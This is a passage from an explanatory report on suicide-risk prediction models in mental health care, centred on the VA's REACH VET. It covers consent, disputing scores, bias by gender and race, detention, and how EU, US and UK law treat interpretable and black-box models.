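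The black box's lead also depends on what staff do with its list. Suppose they phone 90% of the people whom the readable score correctly flags, which is 36 people. If they phone only 70% of those whom the black box correctly flags, because they can't see why it flagged them, they phone 35 and the lead is gone. This happens whenever staff act on the black box's correct flags less than 80% as often as on the readable score's. No study has shown that mental health staff would phone fewer people for this reason, and the service could avoid the problem by phoning everyone on the list.

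The pneumonia project points to a larger danger. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients get weekly visits because of a recent overdose, and 10 of them will attempt suicide with the visits, compared with 30 if the visits stopped. The black box learned from records of patients who had such visits, so it ranks these 200 below the people on its list. If a manager takes this as a reason to stop the visits, 20 more people will attempt suicide, ten times as many as the better model saves. With a readable score, someone might notice that a recent overdose added surprisingly few points and ask why.

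This error does little harm if the service uses the model only to offer extra phone calls, because the 200 patients keep their visits. It becomes dangerous when the service can withdraw care because of a low score. A service could therefore reasonably use the black box to decide whom to phone, but not whose visits to end.

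## What are patients owed when a model shapes their care?

When REACH VET flags a veteran, a clinician usually phones them. The calls have no script, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). But Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), says they go something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". The veteran may never have heard of the model. She might ask whether anyone sought her permission, how she can object if the score is wrong, whether she could now be hospitalized against her will, and whether the caller will believe her if she says she is fine. Only some of the answers depend on whether the model is interpretable.

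### Consent to the score and to the care that follows

REACH VET scores more than six million patients a month without asking each of them. At the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a member of Congress asked how VA tells veterans about AI they never deal with directly. VA's chief AI officer replied that VA publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The inventory had 227 entries in 2024, and veterans who don't read it will probably first learn of REACH VET from a VA phone call.

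One reason to ask patients first is that a risk score is new and sensitive information about them. In *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry*, Doukas, Galanis and colleagues (2026) cover 62 studies of psychiatric tools that tailor care to individual data. They argue that patients should be free to choose which results they receive, and that unexplained outputs weaken informed consent.

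But asking everyone could exclude the people the programme is meant to help. The same review warns that patients with severe illness or social withdrawal may opt out of such tools. Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients will attempt suicide and a model would flag 50 of them. If 30 of the 100 opt out, and the model would have flagged half of those 30, it flags only 35.

A service can reduce the conflict by setting separate consent rules for scoring and for care. Scoring does little harm if the service uses it only to offer help, so clear notice and a right to opt out may be enough. The help needs ordinary consent. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) describes the help that follows a REACH VET flag as "meant to be voluntary", but it is voluntary in practice only if the caller makes clear that the veteran can refuse.

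She also needs to know what the flag means. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that 5.2% of flagged patients attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, compared with 0.04% of all patients. A caller could tell her that about five in 100 people with scores like hers attempt suicide in the next month. That figure comes from testing, and she can understand it without knowing the model's weights.

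When patients share in decisions about treatment, they also have a strong claim to see how a model weighs different outcomes. A model that ranks drugs has to combine its predictions with a judgement about which outcomes matter. If the model ranks one antidepressant first because the drug works slightly better, a patient who dreads weight gain needs to see how heavily the model counted that side effect. PETRUSHKA's fixed weights show this, even though neural networks supply some of its predictions. The predictions themselves can come from a black box if it has been well tested.

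### Disputing a score

Suppose a hospital recorded a patient's accidental overdose as a suicide attempt. She can ask staff to correct the record and run the model again, even if the model is a black box. With an interpretable model, she can also see which errors are worth correcting and dispute the model's rules. She might ask why a missed appointment adds two points when she missed it because the bus didn't come. This is practical with a short scoring system, but few patients could do it with a model that has 61 weights.

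REACH VET flags the 0.1% of patients at highest predicted risk at each facility, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, a VA official. A veteran could therefore get a call at one hospital but not at another with more high-risk patients, even if her record were the same. Even a full list of the model's weights wouldn't explain the decision, and to dispute it she would also need to know the local threshold.

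People whom a model misses are in a weaker position, because they have no flag to dispute and usually don't know that the model assessed them. Any complaint is more likely to come from a group acting for them, as it did with REACH VET.

### How REACH VET came to favour men

VA researchers published the first version of the model in 2015, with 381 variables. Ronald Kessler helped cut it to 61. According to McCarthy, the team used cross-validation to decide how many variables to keep and a penalised regression to decide which ones. The final variables included recent suicide attempts, certain prescriptions, emergency visits and diagnoses, along with combinations of variables, such as marital status and sex. VA introduced the model nationally in 2017.

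In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans criticised the model for using men as its baseline and leaving out military sexual trauma. The Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, then obtained documents showing the model's variables. Its investigation, reported in The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, found that two variables, "divorced and male" and "widowed and male", moved some men up the ranking, while no variable did the same for a group of women. The model also left out intimate partner violence. Both partner violence and military sexual trauma are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one woman in three tells VA's screening programme that she has experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one man in 50.

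Miller replied that VA had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but it was not among the strongest predictors. Divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. In Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, another VA official acknowledged that being male "does have a positive value" in the model but said the model prioritised only the people at highest risk.

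Even if Miller's account is correct, the model could still serve women badly. A penalised regression keeps a variable if it improves predictions across all patients. Women make up about 800,000 of the nine million people VA serves, and an even smaller share of the suicides. A variable that strongly predicted suicide among women would therefore improve the overall predictions only slightly, and the algorithm might drop it. Under-reporting makes this worse, as Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans pointed out. If many women with sexual trauma never tell VA, they are recorded as having none, and women with and without trauma look more alike in the data than they are.

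VA was already planning to revise its suicide-risk model when a Senate bill proposed requiring a revision in September 2024. VA began using version 2.0 in June 2025. The new version added variables for sexual trauma and partner violence and, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, removed race and ethnicity.

This dispute was possible because outsiders could read the model's list of variables. VA would not release data on the veterans it had flagged without a formal freedom-of-information request, so outsiders couldn't measure how the model affected women. Even without that data, they could ask why being widowed raises a man's score but not a woman's. But the developers had been able to read the same list since 2017, and they had looked at sexual trauma and left it out. A readable model gets corrected only if someone with different priorities reads it and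 has enough influence to make the developers respond.

Version 2.0 addressed the criticism but also made the next dispute harder to settle. A journalist could still check whether sexual trauma is among the 650 predictors in its ensemble, but would struggle to find out how much it affects the predictions.

### What testing by group finds

*Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether the old model underestimated women's risk, which a list of variables doesn't show. The study compared patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 with patients who were still alive and had the same REACH VET risk percentile. If a score meant the same thing for everyone, women, like any other group, would make up about the same share of the patients who died as of those still alive.

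| Group | Share of the 2,842 who died | Share of the 14,042 who lived |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Black patients | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Patients with recorded military sexual trauma | 4.4% | 6.2% |

At the same score, women and Black patients died by suicide less often than others. So the model seems to have ranked them too high for their risk, even though it gave extra weight to being male. The trauma figures fit Miller's account, but they may mainly reflect how few of the dead were women. With only 119 such deaths, the comparison can't show whether trauma predicts suicide among women in particular.

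Dimambro and colleagues regard the racial gap as a limitation of REACH VET. Removing race may not have helped, because the old model counted being a white man as a sign of higher risk. Deleting race and changing nothing else would probably have raised Black patients' scores further. The many other predictors in version 2.0 may make up for this, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports "equitable performance across demographic groups".

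But "equitable" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a model gives everybody an accurate probability, but fewer women reach the threshold because their risks are lower overall. It might flag 4% of the men who will die but only 2% of the women who will. To find equal shares, the service would have to lower the threshold for women and phone some of them ahead of men at higher risk. The critics wanted the model to find more women, but correcting the scores in the table would make it flag fewer. Testing can reveal this conflict, but people have to decide how to resolve it.

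Veterans involved with the criminal legal system show how misleading a list of variables can be. Their suicide rate is about 150 per 100,000 a year, compared with about 40 for other patients, and the old model had no variable for legal involvement. A reader might conclude that it overlooked them. The accuracy study found the reverse:

| | All patients | Legal-involved veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 0.1% | 1.5% |
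| Flagged patients who attempted or died by suicide within 30 days | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Attempts and deaths among patients not flagged | 85.5% | 71.9% |

Other variables, such as earlier suicide attempts, had presumably picked these veterans out. The model still missed most of them.

Adding the missing variables did not work. Meerwijk and colleagues found that a marker for legal involvement made no difference. They then retrained the model to predict attempts as well as deaths, and compared three versions that each flagged about 672 legal-involved veterans a month. The version trained on all patients flagged about 79 correctly, and one trained only on legal-involved veterans flagged about 83 correctly. Adding four predictors that clinicians had suggested, including family discord and severe pain, lowered that to about 81.

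None of these differences was statistically significant. Even the gain of four may be an overestimate, because the researchers tested each model on the data they had fitted it to. Testing this way inflates the measured performance of a model trained on about 176 cases a month more than that of one trained on 2,700. Adding sexual trauma and partner violence to version 2.0 addressed a fair complaint, but this result suggests that it doesn't guarantee the model will find more of the women at risk.

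None of these findings required reading the model's weights, so the same tests work on black boxes. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* reports good calibration by age, sex and race for an ensemble of nonlinear models. But someone has to think of testing a group, the records have to identify its members, and the group has to be large enough for a precise estimate. Legal-involved veterans averaged 3.4 suicides a month in the accuracy study, so the true share of their suicides that the model missed could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

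### When care can be compulsory

A VA official told Congress that a person reviews every REACH VET flag before deciding whether to contact the veteran, according to Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025). Elsewhere in psychiatry, clinicians can detain people they consider dangerous to themselves and treat them without consent. A score in the record could influence those decisions even if its developers never intended it to.

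If a hospital detained everyone a model like REACH VET flagged, about 95 of every 100 people it held would not have attempted suicide that month. A phone call does those 95 people little harm, but detention takes away their freedom and may frighten others out of seeking help. If a model overestimates Black veterans' risk, they get some extra phone calls, but the same error in decisions about detention would lock up more Black patients without good reason.

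Ruling out any risk score as a ground for detention protects patients better than requiring the model to be interpretable. Nobody can answer a case that consists of "the computer rated you high risk", and a readable score is hardly easier to answer. If a man is rated high risk because he is divorced and male, he can't dispute either fact, and neither shows what he intends to do tonight. The grounds for detaining him have to be about him in particular, such as what he has said, whether he has the means to kill himself and whether he would accept help at home.

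A rule like that can't make a psychiatrist forget a score she has already seen. In Adam and colleagues' crisis-line experiment, biased orders changed which people clinicians sent the police to. If scores do influence these decisions, it becomes important to be able to see how they are calculated. Suppose a psychiatrist tells a tribunal that a patient has a high score and has also been in hospital twice. If the score already includes points for the two admissions, the tribunal is hearing the same evidence twice. With a points-based scoring system, the patient's lawyer can see this and subtract the points. With a black box, the lawyer may know that admissions are an input but not how much they contribute to the score, and couldn't tell whether an earlier detention was helping to justify the next one.

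### Being believed about one's own mind

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. One form is giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to this, because a listener who knows the diagnosis can dismiss a sincere statement as a symptom. A model's score gives the listener another, seemingly objective reason to dismiss it.

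If a flagged veteran says she isn't thinking about suicide, clinicians still have some reason to ask further. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. But nearly everyone who answers no to that question survives, and about 95% of flagged veterans neither attempt nor die by suicide in the following month. The flag justifies another question and an offer of help, but it is poor evidence that she is lying or mistaken about her own thoughts.

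It is dangerous to disbelieve a patient who says she is at risk just because her score is low. In the accuracy study, more than five in six attempts and deaths were among people the model had not flagged. A low score is therefore not a good reason to send home someone who is asking for help.

Gómez-Carrillo, Paquin and colleagues (2023), in *Restoring the missing person to personalized medicine and precision psychiatry*, argue that predictive measures leave out patients' social circumstances, what matters to them and how they understand their illness. These affect how people interpret symptoms, when they seek help and how they respond to treatment. The paper is mostly about biological measures, but a model built on health records has much the same gap. On this view, a clinician who lets the score override the patient's account is discarding evidence that the model lacks.

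Doukas and colleagues conclude that, in psychiatry, interpretability should outweigh small gains in accuracy. They argue that because diagnosis rests on what patients report, nobody can check an opaque output against an objective standard. This argument is persuasive for diagnosis but less so for predictions of suicide attempts or hospital admissions, which a service can check against its records, even if the records miss some events.

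A readable model can improve the conversation between patient and clinician. If the patient learns that three missed appointments raised her score, she can explain that she was looking after her mother, and the clinician can see how many points those appointments added. But a clinician could also use the factors behind the score to argue with her. Services can protect patients more directly by having clinicians write down the patient's own account before they open the score, and give a reason if they later set that account aside. Both steps work equally well with a black box. Models that process clinical notes need extra care, because a remark such as "attention-seeking" from years ago could still affect the score.

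### When a listed reason does harm

The variables that VA added in 2025 show why patients shouldn't automatically be told every reason behind a score. If a caller tells a veteran that partner violence contributed to her score, her partner may be in the room. A woman who once told a nurse about a rape may not want a stranger to bring it up on the phone.

Reasons can also change how people see themselves. Gómez-Carrillo and colleagues note that labels and medical explanations become part of patients' stories about who they are. Doukas and colleagues link self-stigma to worse mood and reluctance to seek care, but they also cite patients who felt more in control once they knew their risk. They think the effect depends on how clinicians present the information and whether useful help is available. David Shulkin, who brought REACH VET into practice, recalls hearing of veterans who asked, "How did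 you know that this was the worst time of my life?" The stories that reach the head of a health service tend to come from grateful patients, so his account is weak evidence of how most people react.

Doukas and colleagues also warn that telling patients about their risk can alter what they report afterwards. Short scoring systems are the easiest to manipulate. A patient who knows that 10 points on the PHQ-9 leads to an unwelcome assessment can change two answers and score 9, and one who wants treatment can raise their score the same way. REACH VET uses records instead of answers, so patients would have to change their behaviour to alter their score. A veteran who learned that emergency visits raise his score might avoid the emergency department for fear of the consequences.

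The most serious misunderstanding is to mistake a risk factor for a cause. According to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, REACH VET's developers "identified individuals at risk rather than individual risk factors". The model's variables include prescriptions, partly because people who take certain drugs tend to be ill. A patient who reads that her medication raised her score could stop taking it.

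Keeping all the reasons from patients isn't a good solution either, because a patient who hears only that she is at high risk will guess at the cause and may blame her medication. In Miller's version of the call, the caller tells veterans about the risk, offers help and asks what they think, which seems a sensible place to start. If a veteran wants to know why she was flagged, a clinician with a readable model can tell her that the prescription counted toward the prediction because it is common among people who have been unwell, and that she should keep taking it.

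## What do law and regulators require?

The main rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom mostly require information about a model, usually for the clinician and sometimes for the patient. They do not require services to use interpretable models. Whether a patient has a legal right to know why a model flagged her depends on where she lives and how the service used her score. In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its advice.

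### What the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. "Where applicable", they must also cover features that help to explain the output.

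Interpreting a model's output is easier than interpreting the model. If a clinician reads in the instructions that one flag in seven precedes a crisis, they know what a flag means even if nobody can follow how the model raised it. A developer could therefore use a black-box model and still comply, by testing it thoroughly and reporting the results.

Article 14, on human oversight, is a better argument for interpretability. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output correctly and override it. Arguably, nobody can oversee a calculation they can't follow, but the article refers to available "interpretation tools and methods", which leaves room for post hoc explanations. A hospital might also meet the requirement with staff training and an override button, even though clinicians in experiments often followed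 bad advice they were free to reject.

Official guidance goes a little further. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national device regulators, published question-and-answer guidance in June 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance describes a framework for designing and deploying AI devices in a "transparent and explainable manner". It is not binding, and "explainable" could mean an interpretable model or a black box with a SHAP chart.

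### Which mental health systems are high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Under EU device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs that approval. Most suicide-risk models and treatment-choice tools that count as AI would therefore be high-risk, however simple their calculations.

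Annex III includes systems that prioritise emergency calls or emergency patients. A model that advises a crisis line whether to send the police, like the one in Adam and colleagues' experiment, would probably qualify. In its article on the Commission's draft guidelines, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke thinks a chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis could qualify too. The draft guidelines also cover systems that sort people by health status using signals such as EEG, so a depression detector based on brain activity could be high-risk even if it were a regression with only a few variables.

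Adding a clinician to the process doesn't remove a system from Annex III. Osborne Clarke notes that the draft treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification, not a way to avoid it.

The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release a black-box medical device in early 2028 and keep selling the same version to private clinics without meeting Article 13.

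Medical devices may also face fewer duties. The same regulation requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act, possibly including Articles 13 and 14, would not also have to apply. The overall level of protection must stay the same.

### What patients in the EU can ask for

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to explain every step of the model's calculation.

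The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient may be able to demand an explanation when an emergency department uses an ensemble to decide whom to see first. If a community team uses the same ensemble to choose whom to phone, it may be high-risk only as a medical device, in which case the right would not apply.

Article 86's starting date is also confusing. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the 2026 changes postponed only three sections of the Act. Article 86 is not in any of them, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so it is doubtful whether patients can use the right before December 2027.

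The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Blackman and Veerapen found disagreement over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the clearest wording appears in a non-binding recital. Their literature search ended in May 2024, and the Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement in February 2025.

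In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be, because most people couldn't understand either. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

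Suppose a clinic automatically rejects referrals that score below 30, and a patient scores 27. The clinic reruns its black-box model with one more emergency visit in her record, and the score rises to 31. This result accurately reflects how the model treated her data, because it comes from the model itself. But it doesn't show how other changes would affect her score, so a useful answer might need several reruns. A clinic that used a regression with 61 weights would also have to do more than send her the weights.

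The GDPR right may not apply if a clinician makes a real decision after seeing the score. But in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If staff always rejected referrals scoring below 30 without reading them, a court could treat the score the same way. Whether the model is interpretable or a black box, the GDPR also generally requires explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest, for fully automated decisions that use health data.

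AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation, such as when a clinician makes the final decision. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 explanations should let people challenge decisions effectively. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

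### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the question is whether software counts as a medical device at all. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record.
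3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the fourth criterion is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software for decisions about individual patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, sets out how the agency applies the criteria.

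According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends under the fourth criterion that developers provide the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how they developed and validated the algorithm. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the software should give enough patient-specific context for clinicians to review each recommendation. A short scoring system can meet these recommendations easily. A black-box model isn't automatically excluded, but its developer has to show how a clinician could review the basis for its results when nobody can follow how the model produced them.

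Time pressure can keep clinicians from checking the output of even an interpretable model. The FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible, according to another National Law Review commentary. A clinician reviewing a monthly list has time to check each patient's record, but a nurse who gets an alert while a distressed patient is leaving may not, even if the alert shows every point in the score. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

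The software's wording also matters, because the software must offer recommendations and not direct the clinician's judgement. In the crisis-line experiment, "you should call for police help" would be harder to defend as a recommendation than a flag for a risk of violence.

Software that fails the test counts as a device, but it can still be authorised. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, many of which use deep networks to analyse medical images. The test gives developers a commercial reason to make their software reviewable, since they may then avoid the cost of FDA regulation. But a readable score can also reach clinics without the FDA checking its accuracy, so a mistake like the one in the withdrawn ADHD scoring advice could go unnoticed.

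### Generative AI and therapy

The exemption covers software for professionals, so it doesn't apply to an LLM that treats patients directly. In November 2025, the FDA asked its digital health advisers about generative AI devices for mental health, including a hypothetical LLM therapist for adults with depression. It had not yet authorised any such device. Its questions covered benefits, risks, clinical evidence and monitoring after release, and a developer could provide evidence on all of these for an LLM that isn't interpretable.

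Some states directly restrict the use of AI in therapy. Under an Illinois law signed in August 2025, therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Nevada also restricts AI in mental health care and requires providers who use AI for administrative work to check the accuracy of its output.

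These laws make a professional responsible for checking the output but don't require the professional to understand the model. An interpretable model would still be subject to the Illinois restriction on detecting mental states if the law counted it as AI.

### Guidance in the United Kingdom

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025, as part of a project with the health guidance body NICE. The guidance helps developers work out whether their product is a medical device, based on its intended purpose and what it does. A page of general advice on sleep is unlikely to be one, while software that diagnoses depression from a patient's answers probably is. No product is exempt because its model is interpretable or because it is a black box.

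The nearest thing to an official preference for interpretable models is in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, 2020 guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute. It advises organisations to use a black box only after considering its risks and whether additional tools can explain its results adequately. Under this guidance, the organisation has to justify using a black box, as Ibrahim and Hudson want. But this is good-practice guidance, and an organisation can follow it and still choose a black box.

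### The rules applied to three systems

The table shows how EU and American rules apply to three systems. Some answers are uncertain because regulators consider a system's intended use as well as its technology.

| | Six-question scale | Boosted ensemble for suicide risk | LLM that drafts an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk in the EU? | Not on paper; as software, only if it counts as AI | Almost certainly, as a medical device | Probably, if it suggests a diagnosis or level of risk |
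| Can an EU patient demand an explanation? | Only if software makes the decision or Annex III applies | If staff follow scores automatically, or if it triages emergencies | Unlikely if a clinician makes the final decision, unless Annex III applies |
| Exempt from FDA device rules? | Probably, if clinicians can see the scoring | Doubtful, especially for urgent alerts | Uncertain; clinicians must be able to check its basis |

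Readability alone doesn't determine a system's legal status. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so an app that adds up PHQ-9 answers should fall outside it. The six-question ADHD scale from 2017 is harder to classify because an algorithm, RiskSLIM, chose its questions and points. RiskSLIM uses "search and optimisation", which the European Parliament and Council include in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that approve products, but the finished scale only adds points.

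In the United States, the scale's "proprietary scoring rules" could cause a problem, because a clinician can't review how the answers led to the result if an app shows only that the patient screened positive. Showing the six answers and their points would fix this. An app that patients use without a clinician wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

An EU developer of the suicide-risk ensemble would have to document its accuracy and limits and design it for human oversight once the rules apply. A hospital could meet its own duties without being able to explain how thousands of trees combined to flag one person. In the United States, replacing the ensemble with a readable score would improve the chance of an exemption if clinicians used the score for a monthly review, but it might make little difference for an alert that needs action within minutes.

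Whether an LLM tool counts as a medical device depends as much on what it writes as on how it works. A tool that only transcribes an interview may not qualify, but one that adds "moderate depression, low suicide risk" probably does. The developer could help a clinician review that conclusion by linking each symptom to a quotation from the interview, as Chen's extraction system did. A written rationale alone would be weaker support, since it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Covington points out that the FDA's guidance doesn't address AI specifically, so developers have little to guide them.

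If the LLM also interviews the patient, EU law requires the developer to make sure she knows she is talking to an AI, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Generative AI systems must generally also mark their output in a form that software can detect, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied even to systems released before August. Neither rule requires an explanation of why the draft describes her suicide risk as low.
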